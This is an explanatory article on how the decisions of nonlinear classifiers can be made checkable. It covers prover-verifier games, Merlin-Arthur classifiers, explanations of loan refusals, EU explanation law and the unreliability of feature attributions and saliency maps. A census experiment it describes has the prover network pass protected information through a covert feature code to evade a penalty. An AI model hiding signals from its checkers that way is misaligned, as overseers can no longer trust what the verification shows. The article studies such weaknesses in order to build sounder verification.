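# Verifiable decisions from nonlinear classifiers: what a verifier can check, and how checking differs from explaining

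## What does it mean for a classifier's decision to be checkable?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one category from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter classifies an email as "spam" or "not spam". In the notation of the textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a classifier is a function y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the category and θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts.

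A classifier's decision is checkable, or verifiable, when it comes with evidence that a fixed, weaker party can test, and when misleading evidence rarely leads that party to a wrong answer. The idea comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied it to machine learning in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained one neural network to supply evidence and another to judge it, an arrangement they call a prover-verifier game. If a classifier is right on 95% of a test set, its user still doesn't know which of its decisions are wrong. Evidence attached to a single decision gives the user something to test in that case.

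### Linear and nonlinear classifiers

Some classifiers are simple enough for anyone to follow the arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Suppose a lender computes 2 × (years in current job) − 3 × (missed payments) + 1 and approves a loan when the score is above zero. An applicant with four years in the job and two missed payments scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 and gets the loan. A third missed payment would bring the score to 0 and the answer to "no". Each missed payment costs 3 points for every applicant, whatever the rest of the file contains, so an auditor can recompute each feature's contribution separately and add them up. (The auditor learns how the lender reached the decision, of course, and not whether the applicant will repay.)

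This stops working as soon as features interact. The standard small example is exclusive or, XOR for short, which Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, defines as true when exactly one of two conditions is true. Lecture slides from Adam Mickiewicz University, *Limitations & Breakthroughs*, set out what a linear score would have to satisfy to compute it:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | Condition on the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b |
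|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b ≥ 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. Since b is negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, which contradicts the last row, so no choice of weights works. In *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) credit Minsky and Papert with the general result that a single layer of weights can correctly classify data only if a flat plane separates the classes.

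An auditor can't assign either input bit of XOR its own effect on the output. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is 0, and lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ is 1. Averaged over the two cases, the effect of x₁ is zero, and so is the effect of x₂, although the two bits together determine the output. XOR can be written as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, but the last term depends on both bits.

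With two bits, an auditor can read the whole table, but a table for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. Using properties with everyday names as features instead of pixels doesn't remove the difficulty. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) lists XOR and counting among the tasks on which linear classifiers over such properties fail. An auditor can still rerun a nonlinear network from start to finish, but the rerun returns the same category whether or not that category is correct. Another option is to require evidence for the answer itself, without examining the network's inner arithmetic.

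### Prover, verifier and certificate

A composite number is a product of smaller whole numbers. To check without help that 91 is composite, someone would try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on. Someone who is given the number 7 along with the claim needs only one division, 91 ÷ 7 = 13, which leaves no remainder. The *prover* supplies the 7, which is the *certificate*, and the *verifier* does the division. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how the prover found the factor. If the prover had sent 9, the division would have left a remainder of 1 and the verifier would have rejected the certificate.

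Checking a factor is generally much faster than finding one, as MathWorld notes. The time saved is trivial for 91 but grows with the length of the number. Pratt (1975) observes in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* that the written-out multiplication stays short even for large numbers, because its length grows at most as a fixed power of the number of digits.

Because 97 is prime, every proposed factor between 2 and 96 leaves a remainder, so no prover can pass 97 off as composite. But a rejected factor does not establish that 97 is prime, since a careless or hostile prover could also send a bad factor for 91, which is composite. A prover who finds a factor can send it to the verifier, but one who finds none has no such evidence to send. PrimePages' *certificate of primality* points out that a verifier could confirm the failed search only by repeating all of it. Pratt showed that primes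 also have short certificates, of a different and less obvious kind. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on both the claim and the form of evidence the prover may send.

With a classifier, the certificate is typically a small piece of the input or a pointer to one. One task that Anil and colleagues use is to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier inspects that spot.

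### Proofs that leave room for error

Problems like the one about 91 belong to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a verifier can check in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) generalize this idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They want a procedure in which a prover can prove true statements but not false ones, and can communicate the proof so that it can be checked efficiently, however long it took to find. Their *interactive proof* lets the prover and verifier exchange messages and toss coins, but allows a small chance of error.

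A question about remainders shows how an interactive proof works. Call y a square modulo x if some square number leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. The prover claims that y is *not* a square modulo x. In each round the verifier picks a random number z and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send z² or z² × y, reduced modulo x. The prover must say which it was. If the claim is true, z² is a square and z² × y is not, and a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell them apart. If the claim is false, both are squares and look exactly alike, so the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in all n rounds is 2⁻ⁿ, which is below one in a thousand after ten rounds. The verifier believes the claim because a cheating prover would almost certainly have given a wrong answer in some round, even though none of the messages is a proof in the ordinary sense.

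The formal definition limits both kinds of error. For every k and all large enough n, the verifier must accept a true statement of length n with probability at least 1 − n⁻ᵏ, and may accept a false one with probability at most n⁻ᵏ, whatever machine acts as the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the verifier need only trust the randomness of its own coin flips, not the machine it talks to.

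Babai independently arrived at a similar system and named the players. In Babai and Moran (1988), King Arthur does not trust the wizard Merlin, who is far cleverer than he is, but still wants to be convinced. Arthur's coin tosses are public, whereas the verifier in the example above keeps them secret. If Merlin sends one message and Arthur checks it without tossing coins, the result is NP again. If Arthur tosses coins to check the message, the result is the class MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, *Randomized Verification*, define MA by requiring that for a true claim, *some* certificate from Merlin makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3, and for a false claim, *every* certificate is accepted with probability at most 1/3.

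### Completeness, soundness and abstention

Those two requirements are called *completeness* and *soundness*. Completeness is how often honest evidence leads the verifier to the right answer, and soundness is how often the verifier avoids a wrong answer when the prover picks evidence to mislead it. For yes-or-no questions, Anil and colleagues express these in machine learning terms. They require perfect recall, meaning some prover can help the verifier find every true "yes", and perfect precision, meaning no prover can cause a false one.

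Perfection is a lot to ask of a classifier. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, point out that for many classification problems no strategy is perfectly complete and perfectly sound once the certificate has a limited size. They work with probabilities instead, and they give the verifier a further option, *abstention*: it may answer "Don't know!". Turan and colleagues write the two rates as

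Completeness = P[A(S) = y]

Soundness = P[A(Ŝ) ∈ {y, ⊥}]

The probability runs over randomly drawn inputs with true category y. A is the verifier (Arthur), S is the evidence a helpful prover (Merlin) selects from the input, Ŝ is the evidence a misleading prover (Morgana) selects, and ⊥ stands for "don't know". Abstaining counts as a failure on Merlin's evidence but as a success on Morgana's. This is because Morgana can always send an empty corner of the picture, from which nobody could name the object, and a verifier that couldn't abstain would have to guess.

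In an invented example with 1,000 test images, Merlin's evidence leads Arthur to 930 right answers, 50 abstentions and 20 wrong answers, so completeness is 93%. Morgana's evidence for the same images leads to 100 right answers, 850 abstentions and 50 wrong answers. Soundness is 95% because it counts abstentions as successes, but Arthur was wrong in a third of the 150 cases where he named a category. How reliable an answer is in actual use also depends on how often the evidence comes from a Morgana, which neither rate measures.

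These rates are weaker guarantees than the classical conditions of the same names. The conditions for an interactive proof hold for each sufficiently long input, and the only randomness comes from the coin flips. The rates for a classifier are averages over inputs, so the verifier may fail every time on some inputs. Classical soundness also holds against every possible prover, whereas a measured soundness of 95% applies only to the Morgana used in the measurement, and a stronger Morgana might lower it. On small problems, a program can rule this out by trying every possibility. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of census records with 14 features, where there are only 3,432 ways to pick seven. An exhaustive search isn't feasible for images. So when they imagine an auditor testing a company's hiring classifier, the result depends on whether the auditor's Morgana has as much computing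 power as the company's Merlin.

Averages can also hide failure on a whole class. If 900 of 1,000 inputs belong to one class, a verifier that recognises all of them and abstains on the rest has a completeness of 90% but is useless for the other class. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore state their guarantee in terms of the class with the worst rate. In their experiments with images of handwritten digits, Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes when the certificates were very small.

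Nobody can trick a verifier that abstains on everything into a wrong answer, so its soundness is 100%, but its completeness is zero. Either figure means very little without the other. An experiment by Wäldchen and colleagues on census data shows how each can mislead on its own. They trained a classifier to accept only men, let Merlin reveal one feature per person, and penalised him for revealing sex. When they ignored soundness, completeness stayed high because Merlin signalled the person's sex through an agreed code, showing education for men and working hours for women. Morgana could defeat the code by swapping the two features. When they required soundness of at least 90% and raised the penalty far enough, Merlin did hide the sex feature, but accuracy fell to 0.45, about chance. The drop was welcome here because it ended the discrimination.

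### Checkable for whom?

Babai and Moran remark that "perhaps the verifier is more important than the prover", and this is clearly true for classifiers. Completeness and soundness are properties of a particular verifier, and both rates may change with how much computing time it has, which parts of the input it is allowed to see, and what it learned in training.

Whether a decision is checkable depends on who is checking it, so a claim that a classifier is "verifiable" needs to name the verifier. A certificate that a program can check can be useless to a person. Turan and colleagues describe the evidence selected by earlier prover-verifier classifiers, masks of individual pixels, as difficult for humans to understand. A network trained on such masks may classify them with high completeness and soundness. A doctor looking at the same few dozen scattered pixels has to rely on the network and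 its measured completeness and soundness. That may be reasonable, but only the network can check the decision.

The verifier should also be fixed before the evidence arrives, because otherwise a developer could search afterwards for a verifier that happens to accept it. For classifiers, a *designated verifier* is a party fixed in this way. Cryptographers use the phrase differently. In *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996), it means the only party whom a proof can convince. Instead of proving a statement, Alice proves to Bob that either the statement is true or she knows Bob's secret key. Bob is confident that nobody else has his key, so he concludes that the statement is true. If he passes the proof on to Cindy, she learns nothing from it, because Bob has the key and could have produced the proof himself. One use is in voting, where a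 voter should be able to confirm that the count includes his vote without being able to prove to a coercer how he voted. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) goes further with a scheme in which nobody else can even check a signature without Bob's help.

A checkable classifier doesn't need such secrecy and would usually be worse with it. An auditor who finds that a lender's evidence fails the test will want to show this to a regulator or a court, and anyone who runs the same verifier on the same certificate should be able to repeat the result.

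## How do verifiable, legible and explainable decisions differ?

A bank uses a nonlinear classifier to approve or refuse loan applications. It refuses an applicant who earns €2,400 a month, and she asks whether the refusal is right. The bank can answer her in several ways.

The bank could send an ombudsman a certificate, for example three entries from the applicant's file showing two missed payments and a job contract that ends in August. The ombudsman runs a small program, chosen before any applications came in, that outputs "refuse", "approve" or "don't know" from those entries alone. Unless the output is "refuse", the bank has to pass the application to a loan officer. Under this arrangement, the decision is *verifiable* if the ombudsman knows how often the program accepts false evidence.

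The bank could instead write her a letter that sets out its reasoning in plain steps. The letter is *legible* if its intended reader can easily follow and check the steps.

After refusing her, the bank could also run a second program to estimate how much each entry in her file contributed to the decision, and send her the resulting list of factors. That list is a *post-hoc explanation*, which the classifier didn't use to reach its decision.

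| | Verifiable | Legible | Explained after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank hands over | Three entries from the file | A letter with the reasoning in plain steps | A list of factors and their weights |
| The test | The ombudsman's program, with completeness and soundness measured on past loans | Whether the reader can follow and check the steps | Whether the list matches the classifier's behaviour, for example when an auditor changes an entry and reruns it |
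| If the bank is dishonest | Soundness limits how often chosen evidence can mislead the program | A false letter can pass if it reads well | The applicant can't tell; an auditor with access to the classifier might |
| If the test fails | The refusal has no effect and a loan officer decides | The bank rewrites the letter and the refusal stands | The bank corrects the list and the refusal stands |

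The procedure requires a loan refusal to be stopped only when its certificate fails. A loan officer who sees an absurd list of factors may overrule the classifier, but she doesn't have to.

### Having one property without the others

A *heat map*, or saliency map, shades the parts of an input that most influenced a classifier's output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reproduces two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. They look almost the same. The maps explain which parts of the photograph influenced the network, but they can't be used to determine which label is right. An auditor could test a map, for instance by deleting the shaded region to see if the output changes, but a map can pass that test even when the label is wrong.

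A cryptographic proof can make a decision verifiable without explaining it. Suppose the bank attaches a proof that its classifier, run on this applicant's file, returned "refuse". Anyone with the right software can test the proof, and a forged one would almost certainly fail. The applicant learns that the bank didn't invent the result, but not why the classifier returned it.

A letter can be legible and still be wrong. Suppose the bank writes that her debts cost €900 a month, that this is 45% of her income, and that it refuses anyone above 40%. Each step is easy to follow, but her income is €2,400 a month, so the correct figure is 37.5%, as she could check with a calculator. If the arithmetic were right but the €900 included a car loan she had already paid off, an ombudsman who had only the letter would find nothing wrong. Clear writing helps readers find mistakes, but it puts no limit on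 how often they accept a false letter.

Finally, a certificate can be sound but illegible, like the masks of scattered pixels that only a network could classify. A bank's certificate might consist of forty card transactions out of six thousand. A loan officer would see items such as payments to two pharmacies and a petrol station and a €12 transfer, but couldn't tell from them why the classifier made its decision.

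### Can anyone check that she would have defaulted?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful to people who take advice from an AI system only when they let those people check its answers. The paper sets a demanding standard, *complementary performance*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An explanation that only persuades people to agree with a more accurate system will raise their accuracy, but never above the system's own.

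Their main example is a maze. The system claims that a route to the exit exists and draws it, and the person checks it by tracing the line. As with the factors of 91, checking a route is much quicker than finding one. If the line runs through a wall, that route is wrong, but the maze may still have a solution. Most explanations in user studies don't allow such a quick check. If a film review praises the special effects but ends in disappointment, for example, a system may highlight the praise and conclude that the review is positive. The highlights look sensible, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

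Fok and Weld calculate how much a perfect check can improve accuracy. In their example, an image task has 1,000 possible labels, a person is right 80% of the time and a system is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the system is right, she accepts those answers and solves the rest herself, which gives an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. The system raises her accuracy by two percentage points even though it is usually wrong, because she discards its mistakes.

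As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from published user studies. Explanations did not produce complementary performance in 21 of them, including a lending experiment by Green and Chen that used feature importance as the explanation. In three more, explanations seemed to produce it, but people had also reached it with only the system's answer and confidence score. The five clear successes came from a trivia quiz, questions answered from Wikipedia, maze solving and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive explanations. According to Fok and Weld, these are also the only five in which the explanation let people verify the answer.

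The match is striking but limited as evidence, because Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allow verification, and they did so for studies whose results they could already read. The tasks also differ. A trivia question has a definite answer that a reader can recognise, whereas a defendant's future behaviour does not, so the successes may be due as much to the question as to the explanation. A better experiment would keep the task fixed and vary the explanation. Fok and Weld sketch one in which a person must decide which of three exits from a maze is nearest. They conjecture that showing a route to the recommended exit won't help much, but that showing the shortest routes to all three will. That should hold if the adviser is honest, but a dishonest adviser could draw detours to the other two exits, and the person would have to solve the maze again to notice. The verifier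 in a Merlin-Arthur classifier has to withstand this kind of deception as well.

They describe two loan applications with identical entries. The system gives the same advice on both, but one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Because the entries are identical, no certificate can show that this particular applicant would have defaulted. At best, the ombudsman's program can establish that most borrowers with the same three entries did. Even this is uncertain for refusals, because the bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so the ombudsman can measure the program's error rates only on people who received loans.

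### Proving that the bank followed its rule

A verifier can more easily check whether a bank followed its lending rule than whether an applicant will repay. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) count loan approvals among the important decisions that computers now make in place of people. They propose a way for an institution to prove that it followed a rule without disclosing the rule.

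A bank can make its decisions verifiable with two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* is a string that the bank computes from its decision policy and publishes in advance. Outsiders can't recover the policy from the string, and the bank can't later pass off a different policy as the one it committed to. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For each application, the bank proves that the committed policy, applied to the applicant's file, gives the outcome it recorded. The talk abstract *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes the result as an audit log whose integrity the public can verify, including that the bank made all its decisions under the same policy.

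This would rule out some abuses, such as an employee who quietly applies a stricter policy to one neighbourhood. But proving that the bank followed its policy doesn't prove that the policy is fair. If the policy itself deducts points for living in that neighbourhood, every refused resident will still receive a valid proof.

The proof also passes verification when the input file is wrong. Rudin describes this problem for COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, which takes more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one. The person described in the file might immediately spot an error that a cryptographic check of the computation would miss, if somebody showed her the file.

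Kroll and colleagues offer cryptography as a support for oversight, not a replacement. The stated aim in a talk abstract, also called *Accountable Algorithms*, is to give political, legal and social oversight the evidence it needs. A regulator with the power to see the policy could compare it with the published commitment to confirm that it was the policy in use, not a version revised for the inspection. The regulator would still have to judge whether the policy is acceptable.

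### Why she is owed reasons as well

Suppose the ombudsman's program confirms the refusal and the bank proves that it followed its policy. The applicant still doesn't know what she could correct, dispute or change before she applies again. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC argues that without insight into such decisions, consumers can't tell whether they are justified, detect errors or discrimination, or challenge unfair outcomes. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), from Austria's social ministry, calls an explanation "often the prerequisite" for claiming compensation or going to court.

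The applicant's case is the best answer to Fok and Weld. They limit their thesis to people who make decisions with a system's advice, and they accept that explanations have other uses, including audits and legal compliance. The applicant isn't making the decision. Someone else's check can show her that the answer meets a criterion, but reasons allow her to object to the criterion itself.

Stated reasons explain a decision only if they are the real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but they may have nothing to do with the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest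 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for a model's actual reasoning about a defendant. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation supports the model's answer whether or not the answer is correct.

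A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, a bank tells an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. An auditor can test this by reducing the debt in the file and rerunning the classifier. The applicant can act on the explanation if it is faithful to the classifier, but if it is merely plausible, she may pay off the debt and be refused again.

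A user can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with explanations. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon perform better because they trust the nicer-looking highlights, although the highlighted words played no special part in the model's reasoning. The example also shows that usefulness is a poor substitute for soundness, since a developer who wanted users to accept wrong answers would only have to highlight content words every time.

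An explanation can also agree with a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in her data, a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. Her example challenges one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind existing tests of faithfulness, which is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

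*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the faithfulness and plausibility of explanations written by language models, with GPT-4o judging plausibility. The paper acknowledges that its sample was small. Larger models also tended to write better explanations, which could produce a correlation across models even if a convincing explanation is no safer to trust in a single case.

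Fok and Weld raise a more serious objection, that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A correct route through a maze is useful even if the system found it another way. This is true of mazes because anyone can check that the route works. Since nobody can check whether the applicant would have repaid, an explanation is useful to her mainly for what she can learn from it about the bank's classifier, and for that it must be faithful.

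Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that strict faithfulness is achievable, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose information. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular tasks or regions of the input space. For example, a bank might report that its counterfactuals were correct in 97% of reruns for applications like this one.

### Models that people can read from the start

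Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the same observation. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong in one case in ten, she argues, people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. For high-stakes decisions she therefore wants models that are *interpretable* from the start, which usually means restricting their form so that people can use and understand them.

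Rudin's best-known example is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. A bank with a list like this could tell the applicant which rule she fell under, and the account would be faithful because the list *is* the classifier. The applicant could also check that the bank had applied the list correctly, so zero-knowledge proofs would be unnecessary unless the bank insisted on secrecy. Rudin has little sympathy for such secrecy, which in her view protects the profits of companies that don't suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction.

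Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Researchers had described attention mechanisms, which weight a neural network's inputs, as inherently interpretable before later work cast doubt on whether those weights reveal the network's reasoning. The warning applies to large networks with readable components, but it has little force against a model that consists of three short rules.

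A stronger reply is that people can follow a rule without being able to see when it goes wrong. Anyone can confirm that a 19-year-old man falls under the first rule, but not that the police will arrest him. Fok and Weld cite studies in which people did not make significantly better decisions with interpretable models than with post-hoc explanations. Rudin's claim about accuracy is also limited to structured data with meaningful features, where she finds little difference between simple and complex models. She concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she expects that designers can still build in some forms of interpretability there.

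Her case is strong for loan applications, which are mostly structured data with meaningful features. She suggests barring companies from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable alternative is. At the least, a bank that prefers a nonlinear classifier should have to show what it gains. Certificates become more attractive where that gain is large, as it often is with images.

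### What the law asks for

European law gives a refused applicant a claim to an explanation rather than a certificate, but the extent of that claim is disputed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) covers information about the logic of such decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets the two provisions together as a right to an explanation. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) treats Articles 13 to 15 as mainly rights to information, which stop short of a detailed explanation. Rudin adds that it is unclear whether an explanation under these rules has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

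The EU's AI Act is more explicit. Article 86, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The *deployer*, in this case the bank, must provide them for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers systems that the Act lists as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). According to AlgoSoc, the article applies only where the GDPR doesn't already give a right to an explanation. The word "clear" requires the explanation to be legible, but the article doesn't require the bank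 to supply evidence that an outside party could test.

The Act comes closer to verification in its requirements for high-risk systems, which address bias, poor accuracy and lack of robustness. These requirements concern the system as a whole, so a system that meets them may still be wrong about this applicant. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list.

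The postponement leaves the status of Article 86 unclear. The Omnibus doesn't mention the article, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But the provisions that classify a credit-scoring system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already in service by that date, unless their design later changes significantly. If the bank keeps its classifier unchanged, the applicant may have to rely on the GDPR even after 2027.

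## Can an explanation produced after the fact serve as a check?

The list of factors that a bank sends a refused applicant comes from *feature attribution*, a family of methods that score each entry in her file by its influence on the decision. Heat maps are feature attributions too, with one score per pixel. If the scores were reliable, the applicant could learn from them how the classifier used her file, and an auditor could catch a classifier that relies on something it shouldn't. Both need a way to tell whether the scores are reliable.

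### Three entries and a score

Suppose the bank computes a risk score

f(m, t, d) = 3m²t + d

and refuses anyone who scores above 10. Here m is the number of missed payments, t is 1 for a temporary job contract and 0 for a permanent one, and d is the monthly debt repayment in hundreds of euros. The applicant has missed two payments, has a temporary contract and repays €900 a month, so she scores 3 × 4 × 1 + 9 = 21. Missed payments count only against people with temporary contracts, which makes the score nonlinear.

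The simplest gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each entry, which measures how fast the score rises with that entry. The derivatives are 6mt, 3m² and 1, so for this applicant they are 12, 12 and 1. They are accurate only for small changes, and a third missed payment would raise her score by 15, not 12.

*Integrated gradients* is a gradient method for larger changes. It needs a *baseline*, an input that represents the absence of every feature. Here that could be someone with no missed payments, a permanent contract and no debt, whose score is 0. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant, averages each derivative along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the entry has moved. At a fraction α of the way, m is 2α and t is α, so the derivative for missed payments is 6 × 2α × α = 12α². Its average over the path is 4,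 and multiplying by 2 gives 8. For the contract, the derivative is 3 × (2α)² = 12α², which also averages 4, and multiplying by 1 gives 4. Debt gets 9. (Along the way, the method scores people with half a temporary contract, whom the bank will never meet.)

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, don't need derivatives. The method again starts from the baseline, switches the entries to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch adds to the score. An entry's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders. Missed payments add 0 in the three orders where they come before the contract and 12 in the three where they come after it, so their value is 6. The contract also gets 6, by the same reasoning, and debt gets 9 because it adds 9 in every order. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, compares the applicant with a whole reference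 population instead of a single baseline.

| | Missed payments | Temporary contract | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 12 | 1 | |
| Integrated gradients | 8 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Shapley values | 6 | 6 | 9 | 21 |
| Actual fall in the score if only this entry returns to the baseline | 12 | 12 | 9 | |

### What can the applicant test?

She can check that the numbers add up. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both produce numbers that sum to the difference between her score and the baseline's. This property is called completeness in the literature, but *sum rule* is less confusing because a verifier's completeness is unrelated. Some researchers have used the rule to measure faithfulness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods that satisfy it pass that test trivially. Both lists in the table pass, although they disagree about the missed payments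 and the contract.

She learns more if the bank lets her rerun the classifier. Debt is the largest factor on both lists, but if she paid off all of it, her score would fall to 12 and the bank would refuse her again. A permanent contract alone would bring her score down to 9 and get her the loan. The arithmetic is correct in both methods, but twelve of her points come from the missed payments and the contract together. Once a method splits those points between the two entries, neither share predicts what happens when one entry changes.

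Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The idea is easiest to see when the score depends on debt alone. The baseline scores 0 and the applicant scores 9, so the sum rule requires debt's attribution to be 9. If the score rises steadily by one point per €100 of debt, paying off €100 lowers her score to 8. If it instead rises by two points per €100 up to €600 and then falls by one point per €100, she still scores 9, but paying off €100 raises her score to 10. The attribution is the same for both models, so she can't tell from it whether paying off debt would raise or lower her score.

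With several features, the theorem assumes that the method obeys the sum rule and, when features don't interact, gives each feature the number it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients do both. The feature must also vary continuously, and the baseline must put some weight on values outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must contain every function that behaves in the specified way near the applicant and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this last condition for simple questions, such as whether the output rises or falls.

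Suppose a rule uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls near the applicant. Let p be the rule's lowest success rate on any model whose score rises there, and q its lowest success rate on any model whose score falls there. By the theorem, p + q ≤ 1 for every such rule, and tossing a coin achieves p + q = 1.

This is a worst case, and attribution methods may do better on trained models. Most of them give the right answer for a linear score, for example. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested whether the attributions could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of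 the input, including the plain gradient, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Newer work on language models finds a similar weakness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP attributions for 116 internal features with the effects of altering those features directly. The attributions had a correlation with the size of the effect of 0.26 in the linear setting and 0.28 in the nonlinear one, but no significant correlation with its direction in either. An applicant needs to know the direction to decide whether to raise or lower something.

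Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect a classifier whose output can't change too abruptly. By their estimate, about 20,000 runs would give her a better than 90% chance of detecting a model that is sensitive to the watermark, with no false alarms. That is feasible for ten pixels, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

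### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

Some heat maps fail an easier test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. Random weights contain nothing learned from data, so a map that explains what the network learned ought to change.

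The maps from guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM did not change however many layers the researchers randomised, while those from plain gradients and GradCAM did. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed values dropped to zero almost at once. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily have missed that change.

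In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. The researchers compare these relevance maps with the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without using a network.

These verdicts are now eight years old, and one of them depends on the choice of task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that guided backpropagation passes when the images contain several objects and only one determines the label. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the built-in maps of a new image classifier change substantially when its weights are randomized. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but the map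 can still be wrong about what mattered to the decision.

### Deleting what the map highlights

A more demanding test is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's performance drops. But a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may fail because of the holes rather than the loss of important pixels.

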